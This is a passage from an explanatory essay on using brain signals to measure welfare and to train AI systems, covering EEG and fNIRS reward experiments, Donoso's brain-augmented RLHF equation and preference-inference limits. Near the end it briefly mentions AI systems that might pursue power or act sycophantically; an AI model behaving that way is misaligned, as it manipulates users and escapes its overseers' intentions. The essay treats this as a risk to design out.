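Most of these objections compare brain readings with something better, such as an informed choice or an honest answer. Newborns can't give either, and neither can some patients with severe brain injuries or advanced dementia. Someone has to decide for them anyway, and an imperfect measure could be better than a guess. This is the best reply to Fumagalli, and his second claim doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't require agreement on a theory of welfare, because hedonists, preference theorists and objective list theorists nearly all accept that severe pain usually makes a life go worse.

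Guessing about welfare can lead to serious harm. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors doubted that they could feel pain. In 2017 Caroline Hartley and her colleagues identified a pattern of EEG activity that appeared in babies after painful procedures but not after harmless stimuli such as a light touch. The response was weaker when the researchers first numbed the skin with a local anaesthetic. This pattern is a response to painful stimuli, not a neural value signal like those in the vmPFC, but the study shows how researchers can test a signal without relying on choice or speech.

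Researchers can test a measure of welfare by changing something whose effect on welfare they already have good reason to expect. A measure of distress should rise with a stronger painful stimulus, fall after an effective painkiller and stay the same after a fake one. It should agree with other signs, such as grimacing and pulling away, and should not respond in the same way to a loud noise or a bright light. If it only tracked alertness, a sedative might lower the reading without relieving any pain, so researchers would also have to test drugs that affect only pain or only alertness.

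These tests rely on reports from people who can speak. We know that an anaesthetic relieves pain because adults have told us so. To apply the result to a baby or a patient with a brain injury, researchers have to assume that a similar signal goes with a similar feeling in a very different brain. They could test this assumption in intermediate cases, for example by recording the signal in brain-injured patients who can still communicate and checking whether it relates to their reports in the same way when injuries are more severe. Patients who recover might also describe what they felt, although people often remember such periods badly or not at all.

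The hardest cases are patients who may not be conscious. If reward processing can happen without consciousness, a response in the ventral striatum to a favourite song doesn't show that an unresponsive patient is enjoying it. Researchers would also need evidence that she is conscious, and probably evidence that this response occurs only when people feel something. Because scientists disagree about which brain activity produces consciousness, no current test could settle whether a patient who never recovers enjoyed the song.

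Some patients who can't otherwise communicate can answer questions in a brain scanner. In 2010, Martin Monti and his colleagues reported that five of 54 patients with severe disorders of consciousness could change their brain activity on request by imagining playing tennis or walking around their homes. One of the five used this to answer yes-or-no questions. When a patient can answer this way, asking her whether she is in pain is usually a better use of the scanner than trying to read how much she values things. Value readings would be most useful for patients who can't answer, but they are also hardest to validate in those patients.

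Even with these limits, a validated signal could help a doctor find out which of two treatments leaves a patient in less distress. The doctor would only need readings from that patient, taken under similar conditions and good enough to rank two states. Deciding which of two patients should get the only available bed is much harder, because it requires comparing one person with another.

### Robbins's doubt

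In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins argued that science has no way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, because we can look into only our own minds and people's choices show only how each of them ranks things. He said that if we examined two people's blood, we would learn about their blood, not their satisfaction. He would presumably have said the same about fMRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen.

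Robbins accepted that people compare each other's satisfaction all the time, but he thought these comparisons rested on moral assumptions or convention. The economist John Harsanyi later defended them by assuming that people's minds work in basically similar ways once we allow for differences in biology, upbringing and experience. This assumption is reasonable, and it lets us be nearly certain about some comparisons, for example that a person with severe burns is suffering more than someone waiting for a late bus. But it helps little when the difference is small or the two people are very unlike each other.

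Fumagalli illustrates the problem with Adam and Eve. Suppose both eat the forbidden fruit, and Adam honestly says he "really liked" it while Eve says she "liked" it. He may have enjoyed it more, or they may have enjoyed it equally and use the words differently. Scanning their brains would leave the same ambiguity. If Adam's reading is 60 and Eve's is 40, he may feel more pleasure, or his brain may produce a larger reading for the same pleasure. With fMRI, the size of the response also depends on a person's blood vessels.

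People's brains may also differ at rest. *Wealthier men show higher metabolism in brain regions controlling reward and stress* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of middle-aged Korean men in which those with higher family incomes used more glucose in several brain areas that process reward. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show that the wealthier men enjoyed themselves more. But it suggests that a researcher who compared raw activity across income groups could mistake a difference in resting metabolism for a difference in value.

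Kahneman hoped that the neutral point, where an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, would help with comparisons between people. A shared zero would show who is having a good time and who is having a bad one, but it wouldn't provide a shared unit. For example, two thermometers could both read 0 in melting ice, but if one rises by 1 for each degree Celsius and the other by 2, a reading of 20 means 20 degrees on the first and 10 on the second. Context normalization makes comparison harder still, because a normalized signal has no known unit even within one person.

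### Counting noticeable steps

Edgeworth's axiom would supply a unit by treating the smallest increase in pleasure one person can notice as equal to the smallest anyone else can notice. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng revived a version of this idea in 1975. Its advantage is that noticeable steps can be counted, and psychologists already measure them for things like brightness and weight.

But a person can notice more differences without caring more about them. Suppose an expert can distinguish ten steps in pleasure between the cheapest wine in a shop and the best, while a beginner can distinguish only two. If each step counts equally, moving from the cheapest to the best benefits the expert five times as much. Perhaps she does enjoy the change more, but the beginner's two steps could each be large, and counting steps doesn't measure their size.

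A neural version would count how many levels of a person's signal are reliably distinguishable despite the noise:

number of steps = range of the signal / smallest reliable difference.

If two people's signals both run from 0 to 100, and the smallest reliable difference is 5 for one person and 20 for the other, the first signal has 20 steps and the second has 5. A change across the full range would then count four times as much for the first person as for the second. If some of the noise came from the scanner, people who moved their heads during the scan would count for less than people who lay still.

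The number of steps in a dollar also changes with context. A neuron that has adapted to the prices on a lunch menu can register a $1 difference between two sandwiches, but after adapting to a range of $10,000 it would not. The same dollar might span several steps at lunch and none in the wider range. Unless the person gains more from the dollar at lunch, these steps can't all be equal amounts of welfare.

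### Giving everyone the same range

Another approach is to set each person's lowest reading to 0 and highest to 100:

adjusted reading = 100 × (reading − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Researchers often rescale data like this for other purposes. In *Overstatement in happiness reporting with ordinal, bounded scale*, 30 people reported how happy a series of money rewards made them, sometimes on a scale from 1 to 9 and sometimes with any number from zero up. The researchers then rescaled each person's answers to run from 1 to 9 so that they could compare the two kinds of report. This would have removed the information needed to tell who gained most from the money, because a person thrilled by the rewards and a person who barely cared would have ended up with the same range.

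Suppose we could see two people's real welfare on a shared scale. Mara has a painful illness, and her welfare can range from −50 to 50. Jonas has a calm temperament and an easy life, and his can range from −5 to 5. A charity can pay for Mara's treatment or for something that would cheer Jonas up.

| | Before | After | Real gain | Gain after equalizing ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | −50 | −10 | 40 | 40 |
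| Jonas | −5 | 0 | 5 | 50 |

Equal ranges favour Jonas, although Mara would gain eight times as much. The adjustment magnifies his gain because he has less at stake.

Nobody can tell how far the adjustment misleads without knowing the real numbers, and anyone who knew them wouldn't need it. In a 1995 paper, Hausman argued that the only way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied is to match the tops and bottoms of their preference rankings. He thought the results were so implausible that they counted against the idea that welfare consists in getting what one wants. Defenders can say that equal ranges treat everyone fairly, much as giving each citizen one vote does. That may be a good reason to use equal ranges in collective decisions, but people with one vote each can still have different amounts to gain from an election.

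The brain may itself equalize the range of responses across people. If value neurons adapt completely to what a person usually encounters, the best meal in a very poor life will produce the same response as the best meal in a rich one. Value neurons in monkeys adapt only partly, so some of the difference should remain. But a researcher who found similar responses in a poor woman and a rich one would have to rule out adaptation as the cause before concluding that they were equally well off.

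### Rich and poor in the scanner

A few studies have compared responses to the same reward in people with different amounts of money. Scientific American's *Money Talks* describes an experiment by Philippe Tobler and colleagues at the University of Cambridge with 14 people, whose savings ranged from nothing to nearly $6,000. Participants saw abstract shapes, one of which always came before a picture of a 20-pence coin they could win. Poorer participants learned which shape predicted the coin in about 12 trials, and richer ones in about 35. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a scanner, poorer participants also showed larger increases in activity in the midbrain and striatum.

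This is what economists would expect if an extra coin matters more to people who have less money. Tobler said that the study challenges the view that utility can't be compared between people, though he thought such comparisons might be easier with money because it has an absolute scale. But that scale measures only the amount of money. To conclude that the coin was worth more to the poorer participants, we have to assume that the same increase in brain activity means the same amount of value in different people. Fourteen people is also a very small sample for studying individual differences, and the poorer participants may have been more attentive.

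A larger study found the opposite pattern. Maryland Today's *Brains of Children From Less Affluent Backgrounds Show Lower Response to Rewards* describes how researchers scanned more than a hundred 12- to 14-year-olds playing a guessing game. Alexandra Decker led the study, according to Neuroscience News' *Wealth Shapes Brain's Reward Response*. The children won a dollar for each correct guess and lost 50 cents for each wrong one. In children from better-off families, the striatum responded much more strongly to wins. The poorer children also sped up less during lucky streaks.

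If the same rise in activity always meant the same value, this result would imply that a dollar is worth more to the richer children. The researchers suggested instead that growing up where rewards are scarce or unreliable makes children more sceptical of them. They may be right, in which case this would be a real-life example of adaptation to deprivation. But other explanations are possible, and this one doesn't fit well with the idea that the striatum signals reward prediction error, because a child who didn't expect to win should be more surprised when she does.

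The wider evidence is just as mixed. *Emerging ecophenotype* reports that studies of children, adolescents and adults found weaker striatal responses to reward after early hardship. *Subcortical structural variations associated with low socioeconomic status in adolescents* cites a study in which adolescents from worse neighbourhoods had stronger responses to reward. The tasks and the kinds of disadvantage differ, so these results may all be correct.

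A Japanese project aims to measure happiness from brain activity in a way that can be compared between people, so that governments can add it up when they evaluate policies. *Maximizing well-being and agency*, a report published by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), said that no scientific method could yet compare pleasure across individuals. A year later, JST's *Progress Report* said that brain scans from the ABCD study, a large database on American children, showed the "marginal utility of money" falling as income rose, but it gave no figures. The result matches what the researchers expected, which is mildly encouraging. But if we trust the method because it shows that money matters more to the poor, we can't also use it as independent evidence that money matters more to them.

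Comparing two people's signals may be difficult even when they are in the same room, because one person's signal can depend on what the other receives. In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007), pairs of people lay in neighbouring scanners and earned money for correct answers on the same simple task. Activity in the ventral striatum depended on how their rewards compared. A weak response to a payment could therefore mean that the person doesn't care much about money, or that she has just seen the other person get more.

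Suppose a government treated such readings as measures of welfare and gave each spare dollar to whoever responded most strongly. It would favour the poor if it relied on Tobler's results, and the rich if it relied on Decker's. Most people would accept the first policy and look for a flaw in the second, because they already believe that a dollar matters more to the poor.

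## Can AI systems be trained on people's brain signals?

Developers already train chatbots on people's judgements, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. The scores typically predict choices through the same kind of logistic formula that neuroscientists use to estimate subjective value, so an answer that scores 2 should beat one that scores 1 about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read, but people still have to make the original choices, which takes time and concentration.

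Some researchers would prefer a signal that people don't have to give deliberately, partly to save effort. Someone who teaches a robot by pressing buttons has to keep stopping to judge it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, want to help people with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), who may know exactly what they want but be unable to type or say it. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, claims that brain activity contains information about people's values that their ratings leave out. This claim is more ambitious because the signal would have to add to people's answers, not just replace them.

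### Turning a noticed mistake into a reward

When people see a mistake, their EEG changes in a characteristic way within about a second. This response, called an error-related potential, happens automatically, and either a person's own mistake or a machine's can produce it. A single response is hard to pick out from the rest of the EEG, so researchers train a decoder on many recordings of people watching correct and incorrect actions. Robotics researchers were already using EEG signals as rewards in 2010.

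Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis at Korea University, converts the decoder's output into a reward with the formula

reward = 1 − p,

where p is the estimated probability that the person has just seen an error. If p is 0.9, the robot gets a reward of 0.1, and if p is 0.2, it gets 0.8. Many earlier systems used only a yes-or-no verdict, which treats estimates of 0.55 and 0.95 alike. Kim multiplies the EEG reward by a weight and combines it with ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

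The decoder doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose it only labels each movement good or bad, and is right 70% of the time for both kinds. If a "good" label gives the robot a reward of 1 and a "bad" label gives 0, good movements average 0.7 and bad ones 0.3, so the robot can learn which are better over many attempts. But this relies on the decoder's errors being unrelated to what the robot does. If sudden, harmless movements startle people and the decoder confuses surprise with error, the robot will learn to avoid sudden movements even when they're useful.

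### A robot arm that nobody watched

Kim tested the method on a simulated robot arm, which had to pick up a can and carry it to a target without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. One version of the arm learned only from success and collisions. Another also received EEG rewards, and a third replaced the EEG rewards with hand-designed ones for staying close to an ideal path. The table shows how often each version succeeded.

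| Rewards | Middle third of training | Final third of training |
|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 1% | 0% |
| With EEG | 17% | 39% |
| With hand-designed guidance | 25% | 54% |

The EEG rewards clearly helped. Kim calls the result comparable to hand-designed guidance. That description is generous given the gap in the final third, although success rates varied widely within both versions.

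The EEG came from 12 people who had watched a different robot for a study that Stefan Ehrlich and Gordon Cheng published in 2019. Kim trained the decoder on all but one person at a time, and accuracy was typically between 70% and 90%, though for some people it was barely better than chance. During the arm's training, the program replayed the recordings as if someone were watching it.

Since these people never saw the simulated arm, their recordings couldn't show which of its movements were mistakes. That information must have come from how the program matched recordings to movements. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn from feedback about as noisy as decoded EEG, but not that EEG can teach a robot a preference its designers hadn't already built in.

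The EEG version of the arm took less direct paths than the version with hand-designed guidance, and Kim suggests that it was following people's unspoken preferences, such as leaving a comfortable gap around obstacles. But nobody had reacted to the arm's routes, and a version with neither EEG nor guidance took paths that were just as indirect.

### Decoding a program's performance from blood flow

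A group at Tufts University uses fNIRS, which shines near-infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex. Movement disrupts fNIRS less than it disrupts EEG, but the blood oxygen response lags several seconds behind events. The light also reaches only the outer layers of the brain, so fNIRS can't measure the ventral striatum.

In its first two papers, the group tested only whether it could decode a useful signal and did not use the signal to train anything. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) had 25 people watch or control a simulated robot moving a cube, a spacecraft landing between flags, and a bird flying between pipes. In the watching tasks, a program played well at first and then sometimes began to fail. The decoder classified whether the current player, either the program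 or the person, was playing well, based on a few seconds of fNIRS data.

The table gives the decoders' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how many cases a decoder catches with how many false alarms it raises. Guessing would score 0.50. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the decoder on a fifth of the new person's data.

| Task | People in the training data | New people | New people after fine-tuning |
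|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the robot | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Controlling the robot | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Watching the spacecraft | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Controlling the spacecraft | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Watching the bird | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Controlling the bird | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The decoders did about as well as guessing on new people, and fine-tuning helped only a little. An earlier paper, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), appears to describe the same experiment. It reported a higher score of about 77% for telling good play from bad, but most of its decoders also did poorly on new people and new tasks.

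The researchers also tried to predict how far each action was from an ideal one. Their models explained about 80% of the variation for people in the training data. For new people controlling the spacecraft, the models explained 1%, or 23% after fine-tuning. The drop could mean that people's brains respond very differently, but the testing method may also have contributed. Each fNIRS sample lasted 5 to 7 seconds, and a new one began every second or two, so neighbouring samples overlapped. If some samples went into the training data and their neighbours into the test data, a decoder could score well by recognizing a particular moment in one person's recording.

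Even a decoder that worked for everyone wouldn't necessarily detect what people thought of the performance. The researchers calculated the ideal actions using ten well-trained programs, without asking the participants. People controlling a game reported a higher mental workload than people watching, and some called watching the spacecraft and the bird "boring". A decoder could therefore detect effort or attention, which may change when a game starts to go wrong, whatever the person thinks of the play.

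### Training a robot with the fNIRS signal

In July 2026 the Tufts group used the signal for training, in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026). They trained a robot partly on recordings from 21 people who had watched or controlled the simulated robot doing the same task. As in Kim's experiment, nobody watched the robot learn, but here the recordings matched the stored movements that the robot learned from.

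The researchers tried adding the signal in three places. It could change the reward, the program's estimate of how much reward an action will eventually bring (its Q-value), or how often the program revisits a stored experience while learning. When the decoder had classified an action as good or bad, they changed the relevant number to

new value = s × (old value + c × typical value for that class),

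where c is the decoder's confidence and s is a scaling factor. Suppose s is 1, an action's Q-value is 4, and the typical Q-value is 5 for good actions and 1 for bad ones. If the decoder is 70% confident that the action was good, its Q-value rises to 7.5. If the decoder is 70% confident that it was bad, the Q-value rises only to 4.7, so the robot becomes less likely to choose it over an action classified as good.

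Using the brain signal to change the Q-values helped the robot learn faster than the same training data without the signal. Using it to change how often the robot revisited experiences helped a little, and using it to change the reward made almost no difference. The signal did not help if the researchers waited to add the recordings until the robot was succeeding in more than about 20% of attempts.

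To check that the improvement came from the decoded signal, the researchers randomly flipped a growing share of the decoder's outputs. The more they flipped, the smaller the improvement. This is good evidence that the robot was using information in those outputs and not just benefiting from higher Q-values.

But the decoder was trained on data from all the participants, and the labels it learned to predict came from programs that could already do the task. In effect, the brain recordings gave the robot a noisy version of an answer the researchers already had. They acknowledge that the labels may not match what the participants thought. A stronger test would use new people and a question that no program can answer for them, such as how close they are comfortable letting a robot's hand come to their face.

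### Asking the EEG whether to try again

Zhang and colleagues used EEG to guide image generators without changing the generators. They first showed ten people 130 images, each with the text prompt that had produced it, and asked them to press a button to say whether they were satisfied. Participants rated each image twice, and the researchers discarded the image if the two ratings differed. The best decoder predicted the remaining ratings with 81% accuracy.

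That decoder used two seconds of EEG, ending 0.3 seconds before the button press. Its accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press, and removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas made little difference, so it probably wasn't just detecting preparation to move a finger. But the researchers discarded inconsistent ratings, which removed some of the cases where people were least sure and probably made the task easier. They say performance is still limited without calibration for each person. Calibration would be difficult for the people they most want to help, because someone who can't press a button can't use one to give ratings or mark when she decides.

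In the second stage, the system used the viewer's EEG to decide whether to make another image. If the decoder estimated a less than 50% chance that the viewer was satisfied, a separate AI model compared the image with the original request and rewrote the prompt. This could happen up to five times. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% for the first image to 92% for the last. With the older Stable Diffusion XL, it rose from 3% to 28%.

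The researchers compared the final images only with the first ones, and didn't test a version that rewrote the prompt without the EEG, so it's unclear whether the EEG contributed to these improvements. One request was for seven ice cubes and three coins, and a model that can see the picture might correct those numbers without any EEG data. The system used the EEG only to decide when to stop making changes.

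Errors add up when the system repeatedly checks whether to stop. Suppose a viewer dislikes all of the first five images, and the decoder has an independent 20% chance of wrongly accepting each one. The chance that it correctly rejects all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the system would stop too early about two times in three.

### Donoso's equation

Donoso proposes adding brain signals to the training of large AI models such as chatbots, and calls the method "reinforcement learning from human brain". The people who rate a chatbot's answers would wear EEG electrodes or lie in an fMRI scanner while they did so. Training would then adjust the chatbot to maximize the average of

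r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where x is the user's request and y is the chatbot's answer.

The first term, r(x, y), is the ordinary reward model's score for the answer. The only new term contains B(x, y), a number derived from brain activity related to valuation, perhaps in the vmPFC, OFC or ventral striatum, and α sets how much this number counts. The last term is a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from a reference model, usually the chatbot before this stage of training, and β sets how severe the penalty is. In this term, π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives this answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model would have given it. For example, if training has raised an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the logarithm is about 1.4, so with β at 0.2 the penalty is about 0.28.

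Suppose the reward model gives a short answer 2 and a detailed answer 1.5, while the brain signal is 0.2 for the short answer and 1 for the detailed one. Ignoring the penalty, the totals are:

| α | Short answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

When α is 1, the brain signal outweighs the preference people expressed. Whoever sets α has to decide how far to trust brain activity when it conflicts with what people say, and they would need evidence from outside the equation to justify that decision.

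A chatbot also produces far more answers during training than people could read in a scanner. Donoso therefore suggests training a second model to predict the brain signal for new answers, much as the reward model predicts ratings. Its predictions would include errors from the original recordings and its own errors about unfamiliar answers. Donoso notes that brain recordings from as few as six or eight people have improved models of language and sound. But brain responses to words and sounds may vary less from person to person than responses to questions of value.

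Donoso assumes that researchers have normalized the signal appropriately, so that B is a meaningful number. Context normalization in the brain makes this hard, and the usual way of putting sessions on a common scale, subtracting each session's average reading and dividing by its standard deviation, can make it worse. Suppose one session contains poor answers, with readings of 10, 20 and 30, and another contains excellent ones, with readings of 70, 80 and 90. After the adjustment, the best of the poor answers scores 1 and the worst of the excellent answers scores −1. Training a chatbot on these scores would favor the poor answer. Developers could reduce the problem by having the same person read both answers in one session and using only the difference between the readings, but they would lose much of the information about how good the answers are overall.

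Donoso plausibly argues that adding EEG to a rating session would cost little, but EEG is badly suited to measuring the brain regions that Donoso wants to use for B. fMRI would reach those regions but cost much more, and raters would have to keep still during the scan. Donoso hopes that researchers will eventually be able to predict fMRI activity from EEG, but this would add another source of error.

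Nobody has tested the equation. Donoso describes the paper as theoretical and says experiments are needed to show whether the method works. Donoso works for Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne that might benefit if AI developers began collecting brain data. That is a reason to want independent tests, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The case for the proposal is that everything people deliberately say or do comes from their brains, so a complete record of brain activity would contain at least as much information as their ratings. Real recordings are far from complete, though, and in the snack study people's own ratings predicted their choices much better than brain scans did. Donoso cites Zhang and colleagues as possible early evidence that brain signals can help align AI systems with human preferences. But the decoder in that study learned to predict which button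 people would press, so the study doesn't show that EEG contains useful information that is not in the rating.

Researchers could test Donoso's claim by training one chatbot on ratings alone and another on the same ratings plus brain signals, then asking new people which one gives better answers. They should also train a third chatbot with the brain signals shuffled among the answers, to check that any improvement comes from the signals themselves. Donoso accepts that brain data are worth using only if they become cheaper than behavioural data or reveal something that behaviour can't. When people can speak, collecting brain data is unlikely to be cheaper than asking them which answer they prefer.

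Donoso also suggests the more modest step of giving a rating less weight when brain activity indicates the rater wasn't confident. This would be easier to check, because developers could show people the same answers again and see whether the ratings with weak confidence signals were more likely to change. They would also have to show that the brain signal predicts those changes better than asking raters how sure they are.

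So far, researchers have used brain signals to estimate whether someone has just seen a robot make a mistake, how well a game is going, and whether a picture satisfies the person looking at it. Each task was short, and its goal was already clear. Someone's EEG might show that she noticed a robot knock over a bottle, but to learn her values, an AI system would also have to find out things like whether she would want a robot to look after her mother and what she would give up to keep a promise.

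## Would brain signals settle what values an AI should learn?

A woman who can have tea or coffee always takes tea. The natural explanation is that she prefers tea and chooses what she prefers, but she would make the same choice if she preferred coffee and always picked the option she liked less. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an AI system can't tell these explanations apart just by watching her, no matter how long it watches.

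Their result concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer her reward function, the numbers that represent how much she wants each thing. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns those numbers into actions, including her reasoning, habits and biases. If R is the reward function, p is the planner and π is her behaviour, then

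p(R) = π.

The system sees only π, and many combinations of p and R produce it:

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tea, plans well | 1 | −1 | Picks the highest reward | Tea |
| Wants coffee, plans badly | −1 | 1 | Picks the lowest reward | Tea |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Takes tea regardless | Tea |

Reversing both a person's rewards and the planner that turns them into choices always leaves the behaviour unchanged, so every explanation of someone's choices has an opposite that fits equally well. More observations can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann find this problem even when the system already knows what the person would do in every situation.

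A system that always brings her tea may be giving her the wrong drink every time, and she would then lose 2 units of reward. If the system tossed a coin instead, she would lose 1 unit on average, whichever drink she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that a system with no information about the true rewards cannot guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

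### Why simplicity doesn't help

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program for "wants coffee, plans badly" is the program for "wants tea, plans well" with a couple of minus signs added, so the two are almost the same length. Another short program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Under this explanation, she is perfectly rational because nothing she does can be a mistake.

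The correct explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include the strength of this effect for each person and product. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the correct explanation is longer, and simplicity also depends on the programming language. But in any ordinary language an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple, so a system can't rely on simplicity even if the conjecture is wrong.

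People can work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We can't learn all of these assumptions from watching people, because we need some of them to interpret what we see.

### Can a brain scan break the tie?

Suppose a scan shows more vmPFC activity when the woman looks at tea than when she looks at coffee. If this activity represents how much she wants each drink, she wants tea more. But someone could say it represents how much she dislikes each drink, and the rest of her brain picks whatever she dislikes most. The mathematical argument still applies if "behaviour" includes the firing of every neuron. The direction of the signal doesn't settle which reading is right, since some OFC neurons fire less as value rises.

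Nobody would take the second story seriously, because we assume that vmPFC activity is value and that activity elsewhere is planning. Researchers have grounds for this assumption, since vmPFC activity rises with people's bids. But to treat those bids as a sign of value, they had to assume that people bid more for things they want more, which is already an assumption about planning. That assumption is safe for snacks but much less safe for a recovering alcoholic, whose brain activity could rise at the sight of a drink because he wants it, wrongly expects to enjoy it, or is preparing to pick up the glass.

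Brain data are more useful as evidence about the planner. If a scan showed that Bernheim's customer never took in the written fee, we would have reason to doubt that she was willing to pay it. This inference also needs a normative assumption, that people don't choose costs they don't know about, but hardly anyone would dispute it. Zhu's requirement that researchers state and defend a welfare criterion would make the more controversial assumptions explicit.

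### Starting from what mammals share

Biology might supply some of the missing assumptions. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) propose that an AI system should start with a rough idea of human values and improve it by observing people. They divide human values into those we share with other mammals, those produced by human cognition, and those that result from several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian values, they use a list of seven emotional systems by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Panksepp and Biven link most of these to particular circuits deep in the brain. For example, they associate fear with parts of the amygdala, hypothalamus and periaqueductal gray, an area of the midbrain.

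Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly works out that the family dog is nutritious but doesn't realize that the family loves it. Suppose a friendly pat is three times as likely if the dog is a companion as if it is food. A robot that starts with even odds needs to see six pats to reach odds of 729 to 1 that the dog is a companion, while a robot that starts with odds of 81 to 1, because it has learned that mammals form bonds, needs only two. On a farm, though, the same starting odds would make the robot slower to learn that a pig is for eating.

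This is a sensible use of neuroscience, and it doesn't require scanning anyone's brain for their preferences. It could make "loves her children" a much better starting guess than "hates her children and keeps failing to harm them". But we can't tell from the list which of the seven systems an AI should serve. Most of us would want its help caring for our families, and few would want its help acting on every moment of rage.

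The science behind the list may also be unreliable. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), Sarma, Safron and Hay acknowledge widespread concern about whether findings in biology and psychology can be reproduced. They call for a programme to repeat the most important studies before anyone builds on them. They also revise the original division to include human versions of mammalian rewards, such as storytelling and giving gifts.

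### Working out what the brain rewards

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) discusses more direct ways to find out what the brain is trying to achieve. One is to train artificial neural networks on different tasks and see which network's internal activity best matches recordings from a brain area. If a network trained to recognize objects matched best, for example, that would suggest the area had learned to do something similar.

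Networks trained on very different tasks can match brain activity equally well. Mineault and colleagues cite a study of people who spoke only English and listened to podcasts. A network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted their brain responses equally well. Scores for how well networks match the visual system have also barely improved in six years. The problem resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's, because several different goals can account for the same brain activity.

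Mineault and colleagues also suggest working backwards from dopamine. In a simple form of temporal-difference learning, a standard model of how the brain learns from reward,

prediction error = reward + value of the next state − value of the current state.

Rearranging this gives the reward. If the error is 1, the current state's value is 6, and the next state's value is 5, then the reward is 1 + 6 − 5 = 2. Researchers can't observe these values directly, but according to the model they come from earlier prediction errors. With a complete record of those errors, the starting values, and the speed of learning, researchers could in theory calculate the later values and then the rewards.

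Dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal, and their responses depend on the state of the body. Water is rewarding to someone who is thirsty but may become unpleasant once she has drunk enough. What people find rewarding also changes with age. Mineault and colleagues hope that adding brain recordings to inverse reinforcement learning could make it depend less on assuming that people are rational, although researchers have hardly explored this. The method would still depend on an assumption about what the recordings mean.

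Even with a complete list of the brain's rewards, developers would have to choose which ones to copy. Mineault and colleagues want to copy the useful ones and leave out those that lead to aggression, the pursuit of power or sycophancy. That seems wise, but developers would need a standard from outside the list to decide what to leave out. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, one of the roadmap's contributors agrees that developers need not copy brains wholesale. The article adds that many of the most relevant abilities are poorly understood, including how people balance competing rewards.

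### When are brain data worth collecting?

Mineault and colleagues propose judging brain data for AI training by whether the data provide information that behaviour can't, or more information for the same money. They cite an estimate that deliberate behaviour conveys at most about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

Electrodes inside the brain have reached roughly this rate for decoding speech, and fMRI has reached about 7 bits per second for decoding text. An fNIRS system reached less than 0.1 bits per second. EEG reached nearly 17 in one spelling task, but the task relied on detecting responses to flickering images, which Mineault and colleagues consider less relevant to training AI.

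These figures mostly measure how fast people can communicate something they already have in mind, not how much a recording reveals about their values. The snack study gives a better idea of that. If both options are equally likely and errors are equally common in both directions, a prediction that is right 61.3% of the time carries about 0.037 bits of information about the person's choice. Asking the person to choose gives 1 bit, so it would take about 27 independent brain readings to provide as much information.

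That leaves information that behaviour can't provide. Mineault and colleagues mention moral judgement, hidden motives and social intuition as possible examples. Decoders for these would be hard to check. A researcher who wants to train one to detect malice needs examples of malicious and non-malicious people, and usually has to identify them from what they say or do. Mineault and colleagues also report an attempt to train language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions. It showed no benefit, though the dataset may have been too small.

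### Innate rewards and the values people hold

A brain's innate rewards help shape a person's values, but the two are not the same. In an essay for Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes a theory by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes about how these rewards lead to values. Byrnes divides the brain into a "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and builds up knowledge through experience, and a "steering subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution has largely fixed the steering subsystem, which produces the reward signals that train the learning subsystem.

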